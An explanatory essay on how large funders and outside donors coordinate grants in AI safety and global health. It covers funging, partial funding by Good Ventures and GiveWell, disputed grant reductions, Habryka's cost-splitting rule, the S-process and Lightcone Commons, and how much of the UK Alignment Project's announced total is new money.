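If gaps carry over completely, *c* is 1 and the large donor eventually takes back the whole dollar. It takes back half within one year and seven-eighths within three. If *c* is 0.5, it eventually takes back about 33 cents. If *c* is 0.9, it takes back about 82 cents, so the charity ends up about 18 cents better off.

The derivation assumes that the large donor recalculates the full gap every year and pays half of it, indefinitely. It also assumes that *c* is constant and that nobody else changes their giving in response. It leaves out the benefit of having money sooner, which can be considerable for a charity that wants to grow. A commenter noted, and Shulman agreed, that early money might help a young charity expand and so make its later gaps larger, which would reduce the offset or even reverse it.

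The value of *c* probably varies a lot within AI safety. A research group that can't afford a new hire this year can often hire next year instead, so a large part of its funding gap carries over. A campaign to amend a bill has no use for money after the vote. Splitting should therefore protect outside donors to the campaign much better than outside donors to the research group.

As one remedy, Shulman suggested that the large donor pay half of each year's new gap and ignore anything left over from earlier years. A December gift would then have no effect on the next grant. But good projects could stay underfunded for years because nobody paid for them the first time.

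Ali and Karnofsky discussed a compromise that openly accepts some funging. Good Ventures would pay 50% of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of what remained. GiveWell's notes include two examples of how it might do this, with quite different effects on the hypothetical $10 million gap.

If the large donor pays half of whatever remains, the charity gets at least $7.5 million, and each outside dollar adds 50 cents until the gap is full. If the large donor instead guarantees that the charity reaches 80% of its gap, the first $3 million from individuals adds nothing, because the large donor would have supplied it anyway. After that, each outside dollar adds a full dollar. Individuals deciding whether to give therefore have to guess whether the others will together give more than $3 million. If they all expect the others to give little, none of them has much reason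 to give, and the total stays at $8 million. Paying half of the remainder seems better because donors don't have to make this guess.

Ali found ordinary splitting defensible too, although he hadn't seen it in economics before. He liked that the large donor moves first and leaves everyone else a definite amount to raise. He also mentioned the option of publishing a target for individuals while keeping Good Ventures' planned grant secret. GiveWell thought this conflicted with its commitment to transparency.

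### Should a rich funder leave good charities short of money?

Ben Hoffman, a blogger, argued that GiveWell's case for partial funding was inconsistent. If Good Ventures expected to find better uses for its money later, it was unclear why it was funding these charities at all, and if it didn't, it should fund them fully. Hoffman also thought that Good Ventures' fair share, based on the donors' relative size, would be more than 80%, and that it was guarding against other donors' withdrawal before any of them had withdrawn.

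Karnofsky replied that in 2015 his team had thought the charities were somewhat better than Good Ventures' "last dollar", the final dollar it would eventually give away. Good Ventures fully funded grants that looked much better than the last dollar. It split the cost when the advantage was small and other donors' incentives were at stake. Full funding would have made Good Ventures' money do slightly more good, but individuals' money would have gone to worse uses, and Karnofsky guessed that this loss would have been larger.

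A short calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Count the good done by a dollar at the charity as 1, by Good Ventures' last dollar as *l*, and by a dollar that individuals give elsewhere as *q*. Suppose that, under splitting, individuals would fill a fraction *k* of the gap left to them, and that they would give this money elsewhere if Good Ventures filled the gap itself. For each dollar of that gap, splitting does good worth *k* + *l*, and full funding does good worth 1 + *kq*. Splitting is better when

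*k*(1 − *q*) > 1 − *l*

If the funder's last dollar is 90% as good as the charity and individuals' next choice is half as good, splitting is better as long as individuals fill more than a fifth of the remaining gap. But GiveWell could have directed individuals to its next-best charities, in which case *q* might have been close to 1 and full funding would probably have been better. Karnofsky believed the team had a good sense of where most of this money would have gone. Hoffman objected that GiveWell hadn't presented direct evidence of donors leaving, and the case for splitting does seem to have depended on an untested forecast.

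Karnofsky defended the 50% share by arguing that it should reflect what individuals might give in the long run, because a share based on current giving would have brought back the incentive problems of funging. He also worried that full funding would be hard to undo if it turned out to drive donors away. An 80% share would also worsen the carry-over problem. If half of any unfilled gap carries over, a donor who always pays 80% eventually cuts its own giving by about 44 cents for each outside dollar, compared with 33 cents for a donor who always pays half.

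Hoffman's most serious charge was that partial funding misled people. Donors would naturally infer that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that there wasn't enough money to fund them, when Good Ventures had plenty. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had been open about its reasons. He thought most donors simply believed that their gift would pay for bednets that otherwise wouldn't be delivered, and he considered this about as accurate as such a simple message could be. That belief was roughly accurate for a single year, but if the funding gap for bednets carried over to the next year and Good Ventures kept splitting it with other donors, part of the gift would only have bought nets sooner.

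### What replaced the 2015 rule

After one year, Good Ventures replaced the rule with a budget that didn't depend on the size of the charities' gaps, so its giving no longer fell automatically when others filled a gap. The main reason was a change of view about the value of the last dollar. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, imagined four independent ways that Good Ventures might later find something five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, such as reducing risks from AI. If each had a 10% chance of working out, the chance that at least one would was 34%. A saved dollar would then be worth more than a dollar given to the charities, since 0.34 × 5 is 1.7.

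Taken alone, this was a reason to give the charities as little as possible. Karnofsky nevertheless recommended $50 million, similar to the year before, because the estimate was unstable and abrupt changes make it hard for grantees and other donors to plan. He still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but it no longer determined grants to GiveWell's charities. He also regretted devoting nearly all the time he had set aside for this decision to coordination with other donors, and thought the value of the last dollar mattered more.

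In AI safety, Open Philanthropy used a looser norm. A staff member explained that splitting applied only to GiveWell's top charities. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy generally filled the gaps it considered important, but it often avoided providing too much of any one group's budget. In 2017, for example, it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, $3.75 million over three years, and said it was aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the increase in support was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

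Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were to help funders coordinate, to keep grantees independent, and to avoid making their funding "fragile". The norm also affects how much other donors' gifts add. Suppose a group can use $2.5 million, and a large funder is willing to cover whatever other donors don't, but won't provide more than half of the group's income. If others give $1 million, the large funder can give only $1 million. Another outside dollar lets it give one more dollar, just as under matching. Once each side is giving $1.25 million, the group has all it can use, and another outside dollar lets the large funder cut its grant by a dollar, as under funging.

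MIRI's grant was probably closer to the matching case. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raised enough from others to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

### How Coefficient Giving responds to other donors now

Coefficient's clearest recent statements are again about GiveWell. Coefficient now tries to equalise marginal returns by moving money between GiveWell's recommendations and its own global health and wellbeing programmes until the last dollar does about as much good in either. Its grants therefore depend partly on what others give. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) notes that GiveWell raised $307 million from other sources in 2024, well short of its median projection of $421 million. That shortfall made it more likely that GiveWell had strong grants it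 couldn't afford, which gave Coefficient a reason to give more. By the same logic, Coefficient would have had a reason to give less if other donors had given more.

Equalising returns is a partial form of funging. Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget between vaccination and air quality programmes, and an outsider gives $1 million to vaccination. The next dollar for vaccination now does less good, so the funder moves some of its own money to air quality until the next dollar does equal good in both. If returns fall three times as fast in air quality, vaccination ends up with $750,000 more and air quality with $250,000 more. The result would be the same if the outsider had chosen air quality, provided that the funder was giving enough to both programmes to shift the money. The outsider adds $1 million to the two programmes together but has no influence over how it is divided.

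Real adjustments are much less exact. When Coefficient decided on the $175 million, GiveWell's weak fundraising mattered less than a change in how Coefficient converts GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates into its own units, which made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. Seven months later, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the two organisations still had different standards, with Coefficient willing to fund anything above about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark and GiveWell requiring 6 times. Coefficient said it would watch both figures and consider raising its own standard or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell didn't lower its standard. An outside gift could easily affect these decisions, but its effect would be hard to separate from changes in Coefficient's own estimates.

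GiveWell has also moved away from leaving excellent gaps open for individuals. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell says it sets its standard at a level where it expects to fully fund everything above it. With more money, it can therefore make grants it would otherwise have turned down. It estimated that lowering the standard from 8 times its benchmark to 6 might lead to about $90 million of extra grants in 2026. A donor to GiveWell is in effect paying for grants near the standard, even if the programme named on the receipt is far above it. This seems more honest than the 2015 arrangement, because donors don't have to believe that the best programmes would go unfunded without them. GiveWell has also promised to tell donors if it comes to think their money would do more good elsewhere.

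A 50% share no longer seems to be the rule for individual grants either. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell gave $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Coefficient paid $212 million, or 77%.

These statements concern global health and don't include a formula for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* comes closest. It describes how Coefficient advises partner donors, one of whom chooses AI safety and farm animal welfare grants case by case. Coefficient says it recommends grants to each partner according to where their marginal funding "can make the most difference". In principle, this should steer partners away from grants that Good Ventures would have made anyway. But partners have to rely on Coefficient's judgement about what Good Ventures would have done. Before funding a grant, they would do well to ask how much of it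 Good Ventures would otherwise cover.

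## How do AI safety funders divide the cost of a project they both want?

The few large AI safety funders often like the same projects and could ask each other who should pay, but the giver's dilemma gives each of them a reason to wait for the others. Lightcone Commons contrasts nonprofit funding, where "everyone wants to be last", with investing, where people want to be first into a good company because early money buys the most equity.

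### The disputed $200,000

In 2024, a commenter on a public forum accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of going back on a promise, but later withdrew the accusation. The commenter had heard second-hand that Open Philanthropy approved a grant to an AI safety project that could still use more money, and that after SFF promised the project money too, Open Philanthropy cut its own unpaid grant by exactly that amount. The commenter withdrew the accusation after learning that events had happened in a different order.

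Someone involved in the project, who asked to stay anonymous, gave the corrected account. The project had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions with it in late 2022 and early 2023. At some point it received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants, which selected people can make quickly, before SFF's main round ends. Open Philanthropy then confirmed that it would fund the project and offered the amount in the project's lower budget scenario, minus the $200,000. It had not previously promised more.

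The recipient could see why Open Philanthropy wouldn't pay as much as it would have paid alone, but still thought something was wrong. SFF's money had replaced Open Philanthropy's dollar for dollar, and Open Philanthropy hadn't talked to SFF about it. Suppose the lower budget was $600,000 (the real figure isn't public). Open Philanthropy would then have paid $400,000, and the project would have had the same $600,000 as if SFF had given nothing. Open Philanthropy could have spent the other $200,000 on something else it liked, while SFF had no such choice.

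The recipient regretted not making it clear enough that part of SFF's money wasn't restricted to the programme Open Philanthropy was funding. If half of SFF's $200,000 was meant for the organisation's other work, deducting the full amount from Open Philanthropy's grant would leave the programme $100,000 short of its $600,000 budget.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied to the original accusation that they didn't recognise the project and wanted more context, but agreed that "it's not good to fully funge against incoming funds" from other grantmakers after agreeing to fund something. According to the corrected account, Open Philanthropy hadn't yet agreed to an amount when the SFF money arrived, so it didn't break this principle. From SFF's point of view, though, the order of events makes no difference, because its $200,000 added just as little to the project's budget either way. A rule against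 cutting promised grants mainly protects recipients, who may already have hired people because of the promise.

### When is it reasonable to cut a grant?

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended such reductions from experience. Open Philanthropy had approved a grant of *X* to Nanda, but paid *X* − *y* because another grantmaker had given a smaller amount, *y*. Nanda considered this "extremely reasonable". The money was for salary over a fixed period of research, partly to replace a grant from the crypto exchange FTX that had fallen through, and Nanda wouldn't have worked for longer if both funders had paid in full. The commenter who had originally complained agreed that the reduction was reasonable in that case.

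When a recipient can't use any more money, one funder's grant displaces another's, and the only question is who saves the money. If Nanda needed $100,000 and the other grantmaker had given $40,000, Open Philanthropy saved $40,000 by coming second. If it had come first and paid the full $100,000, the other grantmaker would have saved the $40,000 instead. The two could have shared the saving, but they would have had to talk, and Nanda hadn't told the other grantmaker about the Open Philanthropy grant. Nanda later thought it might have been courteous to do so.

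The disputed project was probably in a different position. It had given Open Philanthropy a lower budget scenario, which implies there was also a higher one, and SFF's $200,000 could presumably have moved it some way towards the higher budget. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons for preferring the lower figure, but the recipient's account doesn't include them.

Nanda suggested two reasons why a funder might cut a grant even if the recipient wants more. First, a funder may be willing to pay only its fair share of a project, but waiting for every other funder to decide would delay the project. It could instead offer the full amount now and say that it will pay only half if another funder joins later. Second, too much money can harm a project. Nanda knew of several AI safety projects that had tried to grow too fast. If a funder thinks a project is good with $100,000 but worse with $200,000,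 and another funder also gives $100,000, the first funder will think its own grant is now making things worse.

These reasons can justify some reductions, but only the second can justify a full one. A funder that wants to pay its fair share should still pay something when another funder arrives. Nanda also acknowledged that the practice could discourage other grantmakers from supporting anything Open Philanthropy might fund, and that it tempts grantees to be dishonest about their other funding.

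Oliver Habryka took a stricter view. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, and had recommended grants for SFF and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants. Habryka thought that funders should usually let promised funding stand, because full funging "creates really annoying fundraising dynamics", but saw a coordination problem and accepted that a funder might sometimes take back part of a grant.

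The participants disagreed less than the original accusation suggests. They generally favoured keeping promises, and Nanda's conditional offer allows for that, since a funder that promises "$100,000, or $50,000 if someone else joins" keeps its word by paying $50,000 when someone else does. Nanda also thought that reducing a grant by a share of what others give was probably better than reducing it by the full amount. These arrangements depend on recipients disclosing their other funding, because funders can't otherwise know what others are giving.

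Recipients are less willing to disclose other grants the more a funder cuts its own grant in response. If the funder cuts by the full amount of any other grant, a recipient who reports another $200,000 gains nothing, while one who hides it keeps all of it. If the funder cuts by half the other grant, a recipient who reports it still gains $100,000. Recipients would still be tempted to hide the money, but honest ones would have a reason to look for other funders.

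These norms are informal, and the evidence for them is one discussion among a few people. The Open Philanthropy employee did not announce a policy, and nobody described a penalty for funders who don't follow the norms.

### Habryka's rule for two equal funders

Habryka also described a rule for two funders who give away about the same amount each year but favour different levels of funding for an organisation. If one favours a total of *A* and the other a total of *B*, the first pays *A*/2 and the second pays *B*/2, so the organisation gets the average of *A* and *B*.

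Suppose funder A thinks a project should have $100,000 and funder B thinks it should have $150,000. Under full funging, each tops the project up to its preferred level. If A goes first, it pays $100,000 and B adds $50,000. If B goes first, it pays the whole $150,000 and A pays nothing. The project gets $150,000 either way. Under Habryka's rule, A pays $50,000 and B pays $75,000 regardless of the order, so the project gets $125,000.

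The rule is harder to apply after money has been promised. Habryka considered the case where one funder has already paid its full amount and then hears that another has raised the total to the higher level. The first funder could reasonably take back half of the excess. In the example, A has given $100,000 and B has added $50,000, so A takes back $25,000. The total falls to $125,000, the same as before, but A has now paid $75,000 and B only $50,000. A still pays more than B because it went first, although it was less keen on the project.

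Oddly, the rule can also leave a project with less money when a second funder is interested. B would have given the project $150,000 if A had never heard of it, but because A likes it too, the project gets $125,000. This makes sense if B treats A's lower figure as evidence that the last $50,000 would do less good than B thought, but less sense if A's figure is lower only because A has better uses for its own money.

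The rule also relies on neither funder adjusting its grant afterward. Once they have paid $125,000 between them, B still thinks the project should have another $25,000 and could pay it. A thinks the project has $25,000 too much and would like to cut its own grant. If both keep adjusting, A ends up paying nothing and B pays the full $150,000, as if B had gone first under full funging. So Habryka's rule is workable between funders who trust each other and expect to deal with each other again, but it would be hard to extend to a large group.

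### How the S-process divides a bill

The S-process is a grant procedure in which funders and evaluators enter their spending preferences and software divides the cost of the projects they both want. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round with six evaluators and two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Each evaluator specifies a marginal value function for each applicant, which gives the evaluator's estimates of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The software then takes the evaluators in turn and allots money from each to the applicant for which that evaluator values the next dollar most. Funders specify similar functions for the evaluators to indicate how much money they want to entrust to each.

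Turn-taking divides costs without negotiation. If A and B from the earlier example take turns giving $10,000, and the project is the best remaining option for both, then after ten turns it has $100,000, half from each. A now prefers something else and stops funding the project. B takes five more turns, which brings the total to $150,000, with $50,000 from A and $100,000 from B.

In practice the shares can be very uneven. SFF's published list for that round includes four organisations that were to get money from FLI, all of which Tallinn was also due to support. AI Impacts, a research group, was to get $162,000 from FLI and $179,000 from Tallinn through the S-process. The Future Society, a policy organisation, was to get $365,000 from FLI and only $11,000 from Tallinn. The two funders could trust different evaluators and adjust the final amounts themselves, so the list gives little indication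 of what either would have paid if the other had not contributed.

SFF also had to account for money that arrived before its round ended. Lightspeed Grants was running at the same time, with many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. SFF waited for the Lightspeed amounts and included them in its own calculation to avoid overfunding anyone. This was funging, but mostly between two channels for Tallinn's money, so there was little reason for anyone to object.

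Speculation grants worked in a similar way. If the S-process later recommended more than an applicant had already received, SFF deducted the early grant and paid the difference. It deducted the $72,000 that AI Impacts had received early from its $179,000 recommendation. If the early grant was larger than the recommendation, the applicant kept the larger sum. The Topos Institute had already received $70,000 when the S-process recommended $4,000. Including a $1 million grant that Tallinn had made directly to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, early grants exceeded the later recommendations by $2.51 million, or about 12% of the round's expected total. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the corresponding excess is $0.59 million. Early funders therefore sometimes pay more than the full group would have chosen to, though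 this doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

### What Lightcone Commons adds

In July 2026, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a platform that opens this kind of process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka's team had helped build the software behind SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which together had used it to distribute more than $100 million. The main steps are these:

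1. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which lists projects and states how far to fund each one before moving on to the next. A funder can do the same, and can also put evaluators in its order, for example by giving to one evaluator until that person's next recommendation is only as good as another's.
2. When several participants want to fund the same project or evaluator, the software divides the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. If one of them wants to go further than the others, it pays for the rest alone.
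3. Funders can simulate where their money would go, and can leave without paying anything. If any funder changes its budget or its order, all the others get a chance to change theirs.
4. The round ends only when every funder has approved its final list of grants. Each then has two months to pay. Lightcone bars any funder that fails to do so from all future rounds, and tries to find a replacement for the affected organisations.

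If A and B have equal budgets, they split the first $100,000 equally and B pays the last $50,000 alone, as in the turn-taking example. If A's budget is three times B's, A pays $75,000 of the first $100,000, and each pays $75,000 in total.

When funders rely on evaluators, costs are divided twice. Say one funder has $2 million, another has $1 million, and both want an evaluator, Priya, to have a budget of $600,000. They contribute $400,000 and $200,000. Priya and Tom, an evaluator with $300,000 from other funders, then both recommend that a project receive $90,000. Priya's budget is twice Tom's, so $60,000 comes from her budget and $30,000 from his. The $2 million funder has in effect paid $40,000 towards a project it may never have looked at.

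The approval step is the clearest improvement on the 2022–23 case, in which Open Philanthropy could see SFF's grant and respond to it, but SFF could not respond in turn. On Lightcone, a funder that sees another cut its contribution can change its own plans or refuse to approve the result. This gives the keener funder some bargaining power that it wouldn't have if it had already paid. It could also lead to funders changing their plans endlessly. Habryka thinks this is very unlikely, but would arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round if it happened.

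Lightcone also tries to stop early grants from saving slower funders money. A funder can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allots to the project goes back into that person's budget. Suppose someone gives the example project $20,000 in advance, and A and B then bring its total to $150,000. The project receives another $130,000, the early grantor gets $20,000 back, and A and B together pay the full $150,000. Under SFF's deduction, the project would also have ended up with $150,000, but the early grantor would not have got the $20,000 back.

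The early grantor still takes a risk, because it gets no automatic refund if the next round allots the project nothing. Habryka encourages funders to partly reimburse early grants that almost made the cut. That seems right, since refunding every early grant in full would remove the grantor's reason to choose carefully.

Habryka aimed to announce the first round's recommendations by 23 October 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and released a report on them. In July, Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Lightcone later raised its forecast to $45 million, but neither figure is an estimate of how much of that money would be new.

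### What does each rule reward?

A funder can often save money by pretending to care less about a project than it does. The table shows the result of each rule in the example, then how much A would save by claiming to favour only $60,000 instead of $100,000, assuming B still acts as if it favours $150,000.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Project gets | A saves by claiming $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
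| Full funging, A gives first | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Full funging, B gives first | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Habryka's rule | $50,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 | $20,000 |
| Lightcone, equal budgets | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Lightcone, A's budget three times B's | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |

Full funging rewards delay and secrecy, as in Alice and Bob's dilemma. The other two rules are much better because the result doesn't depend on who moves first, at least when the funders agree in advance. But A can still gain under both by understating its interest.

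Under Habryka's rule, A's understatement costs the project $20,000, because it gets $105,000 instead of $125,000. Under Lightcone's rule, the project still gets $150,000, but B pays an extra $20,000. Lightcone's rule therefore protects recipients better from a funder's understatement, but it leaves enthusiastic funders more exposed.

B has much less reason to understate its interest. If it claims to favour only $100,000 on Lightcone, it saves $50,000, but the project loses $50,000, and B thought the project was the best use of that money. The kind of exaggeration that David Barry warned about in the SCI case doesn't help B either, because each funder's claim affects only its own payment. Under Habryka's rule, B could claim to favour $200,000, which would bring the project up to $150,000, but B would pay the extra $25,000 itself.

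If B pays that extra $25,000 openly, A has paid $50,000 and B $100,000, the same split that Lightcone gets for equal budgets. The two rules differ only in whether the keener funder may go beyond the average. Lightcone allows this and gives no one a veto over anyone else's grants. SFF likewise designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes.

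This is a good approach to unusual projects, which a committee might reject. It's riskier when a funder believes that more money would do harm, as in Nanda's example of projects that grow too fast. If A thinks that anything above $100,000 would damage the project, under Lightcone's rule A can explain this to B but can't stop B from giving more. Habryka's rule at least moves the total halfway towards the amount A prefers.

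Lightcone's rule also makes A pay for something B would have funded alone, so A's $50,000 in effect goes to B's next choice. This may be a fair way to share the cost, and B may be more willing to keep giving if it doesn't always have to pay for the projects everyone likes.

When a new funder joins a round, some of its money ends up paying for the others' second choices. Suppose two funders have $1 million each, and both most want to support a $900,000 project. They pay $450,000 each and spend their remaining $550,000 on separate second choices. A third funder then joins with $1 million and the same first choice. Each funder now pays $300,000 towards the shared project and has $700,000 left for its second choice. The project still receives $900,000, so the new funder's $1 million has added $700,000 to its own second choice and $150,000 to each of the others'.

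If the newcomer had waited for the others to pay for the shared project, it could have spent its full $1 million on its own second choice. If it had gone first and paid for the project alone, it would have had only $100,000 left for its second choice. Lightcone's rule is a compromise between these outcomes, and a newcomer can estimate in advance what it will cost. In all three cases, total spending rises by $1 million, as long as the others spend what they save.

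### Can a funder avoid paying its share?

Under simple turn-taking, an evaluator can pay less by pretending to rank popular projects lower and leaving them until later. Suppose two evaluators, Cara and Dan, have $100,000 each. Both most want to fund a shared project that needs $100,000, and each also has a favourite that needs $50,000 and doesn't interest the other. If both are honest, they each pay $50,000 to the shared project and $50,000 to their favourite. If Cara pretends to prefer her favourite, her first $50,000 goes there while Dan puts $50,000 into the shared project. They then split the remaining $50,000. Cara has paid for everything she wanted and has $25,000 left, while Dan's favourite gets only $25,000. Lightcone's rule, as Habryka states it, depends on how much each participant wants to fund a project, not on who reaches it first, so it should prevent this tactic.

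A funder can still leave the round. B could stay out, let A pay $100,000, and then give the project $50,000 directly. B would pay $50,000 instead of $100,000 for the same result. Lightcone's funders keep full control of their money, so the platform can't prevent this, and it would be hard to prove that B had done it on purpose.

A less obvious way for a funder to save money is to bring only part of its budget to the platform. Lightcone divides costs in proportion to what each funder gives in that round, not its total giving. If two funders each bring $10 million, each pays half the cost of anything they both want. If one brings only $2 million and gives away its other $8 million by itself, it pays a sixth, so its bill for a shared $600,000 project falls from $300,000 to $100,000. But it would lose the platform's help with the other $8 million, including the chance to share those costs, so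 this won't always be worthwhile.

The split depends heavily on which budget is used. According to the tentative list of funders for the first round, Tallinn planned to give $10 million, on the condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million. If both wanted the same project funded to $90,000, a split based on these amounts would have Tallinn pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. But Moskovitz is by far the larger funder of AI safety once his giving through Good Ventures is included, so a split based on total giving would have him pay nearly all of the $90,000. That might be fairer, but it would be much harder to administer, because funders would have to agree on which of each other's grants to count. It could also discourage the largest funders from joining.

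Lightcone's openness limits some of this behaviour. All funders and evaluators on the platform can see evaluators' funding orders by default, and funders choose whom to trust partly based on how evaluators explain themselves. One evaluator who has taken part in four SFF rounds thinks that people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious, and that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try.

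That is encouraging, though it probably applies more to crude tricks than to modest understatement. If A claims to favour $60,000, nobody can check whether its real figure was $100,000. Openness also makes it easier for a funder to see which projects others will pay for, and so to avoid paying for them itself. Lightcone Commons calls its rule imperfect but "good enough". That may well be true for a small group of funders who know each other and expect to share many more bills. It's less clear that it would stay true if dozens of new funders joined who had no history with each other and no particular reason to care about their reputation on the platform.

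## How much of a joint AI fund's announced total is new money?

To calculate a real fund's additionality rate, an outsider has to find out how much each member paid, which budget the money came from, and what the member would otherwise have done with it. Funders usually publish a few of the amounts but very little about the budgets or the alternative uses. Their announcements do contain clues, such as the name of an older programme that is paying for the new grants.

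### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project. This joint fund pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced over £15 million and three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million per project, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital.

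By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the extra £12 million and six new partners. It also named the first 60 projects, which AISI and its reviewers had picked from more than 800 applications. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The release gives no breakdown of the other £6.4 million.

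Parliament hasn't obtained a breakdown either. In written answers republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described a consortium distributing "up to £15m" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)) and later "up to £27m" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but he didn't say how much of either sum came from each partner. The table shows what the partners' own announcements add.

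| Partner | Published amount | Form | Existing money it may have drawn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none | Grants and staff time | Its earlier grant programmes |
| OpenAI | £5.6M ($7.5M) | Grant | Not stated |
| AWS | Up to £5M | Cloud credits | Not stated |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | C$1M (about £0.55M) | Grants to Canadian researchers | A research programme that awarded C$2.4M in 2025 |
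| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | none | Not stated | Its £59M Safeguarded AI programme |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | none | Not stated | More than $30M already raised from donors |
| Anthropic | none | At least partly computing | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Australian government and others | none | Not stated | Not stated |

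Even if Amazon's credits count in full, the published amounts add up to about £11.2 million, or 41% of the headline total. The other £16 million or so presumably includes a large contribution from the UK government. Whether that contribution was new affects the overall rate more than anything in the table.

The Canadian share is the easiest to trace. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme of outside research. That programme was already making grants almost two months before the Alignment Project existed, when Brooks (2025) reported ten projects at C$100,000 each in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, put the programme's 2025 awards at C$2.4 million.

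Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, appears to describe how the same C$1 million is being spent. Four Canadian projects each get C$165,000 for one year, for a total of C$660,000. That would rise to C$1.32 million if all four get the second year that CIFAR says is possible. CIFAR funds them under its existing programme and counts them towards the British-led total, so this is aligned grantmaking. If the programme's budget was already fixed, the C$1 million is at most new to alignment research and adds no money to AI safety as a whole. CIFAR might have received a larger budget in order to join, but neither government's announcement mentions one.

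The British contributions are harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two programmes that AISI ran before the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with up to £200,000 per project, and an earlier scheme funded 20 projects on risks to society's infrastructure. AISI then encouraged applicants rejected by those programmes to apply to the Alignment Project. If the new fund replaced a second Challenge Fund, AISI's share may have added little to what AISI would have spent on outside research anyway.

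AISI asked Challenge Fund applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Aid agencies apply the same test to subsidised firms, and it's a sensible way to pick projects. However, every project in a fund can pass it even if the fund adds no money. This happens if AISI would otherwise have spent the same amount on different projects that also needed it. The fund's projects then exist because of the fund, but they replace the ones AISI would have supported.

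ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, had already announced its own AI safety programme. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put that programme at £59 million, nearly four times the Alignment Project's launch total. ARIA's Nora Ammann said the joint work would complement ARIA's programme. In the launch announcement, the head of the research council representing UKRI spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with AISI, which is weak evidence that UKRI was aligning existing work rather than adding a new budget. AISI, ARIA and UKRI all get their money from the same government department. So if ARIA's contribution came out of its £59 million, or UKRI's out of its normal research budget, the department was moving money between its own programmes, much as Tallinn does between SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

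AISTOF's contribution is probably the least additional for AI safety. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a pooled fund whose donors had given more than $30 million to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If AISTOF had not paid into the Alignment Project, it would very likely have granted the money to another AI safety project, unless its donors gave more because of the opportunity to join.

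The partner list can also overstate the number of funders. Renaissance Philanthropy appears on it as a supporter, and OpenAI says Renaissance is helping to administer OpenAI's grant. Renaissance may also have contributed its own money, but its presence on the list doesn't show that.

### How much is £5 million of cloud credits worth?

The July 2025 announcement doesn't specify how AWS valued its credits or whether the £15 million includes them. If it does, as much as a third of the launch total was computing credits, leaving about £10 million for everything else. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance to applicants doesn't settle the question. Its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists £15 million as the sum available to distribute and elsewhere mentions a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", while its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*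 describes a single funding package that may combine cash with credits.

The value of credits also differs between the company that supplies them and the researchers who use them. Suppose AWS promises £5 million of credits at its normal prices, each £1 of credits used costs it 40p to supply, and researchers use £4 million worth. Without the credits, they would have spent £1 million of their grants on cloud computing. AWS has then spent £1.6 million. The researchers have saved £1 million in cash and received another £3 million of computing that they wouldn't have bought at full price. The credits are therefore worth between £1 million and £4 million to them, depending on how useful the extra computing is.

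The best single measure of what the AWS credits add would be what recipients would have paid for the credits they used, minus the value of any free computing AWS would have given them anyway. This differs from the £5 million in the announcement because the credits' value depends on who receives them. They could be worth almost nothing to a mathematician working on proofs, while a university team that trains models might value them at close to the full price.

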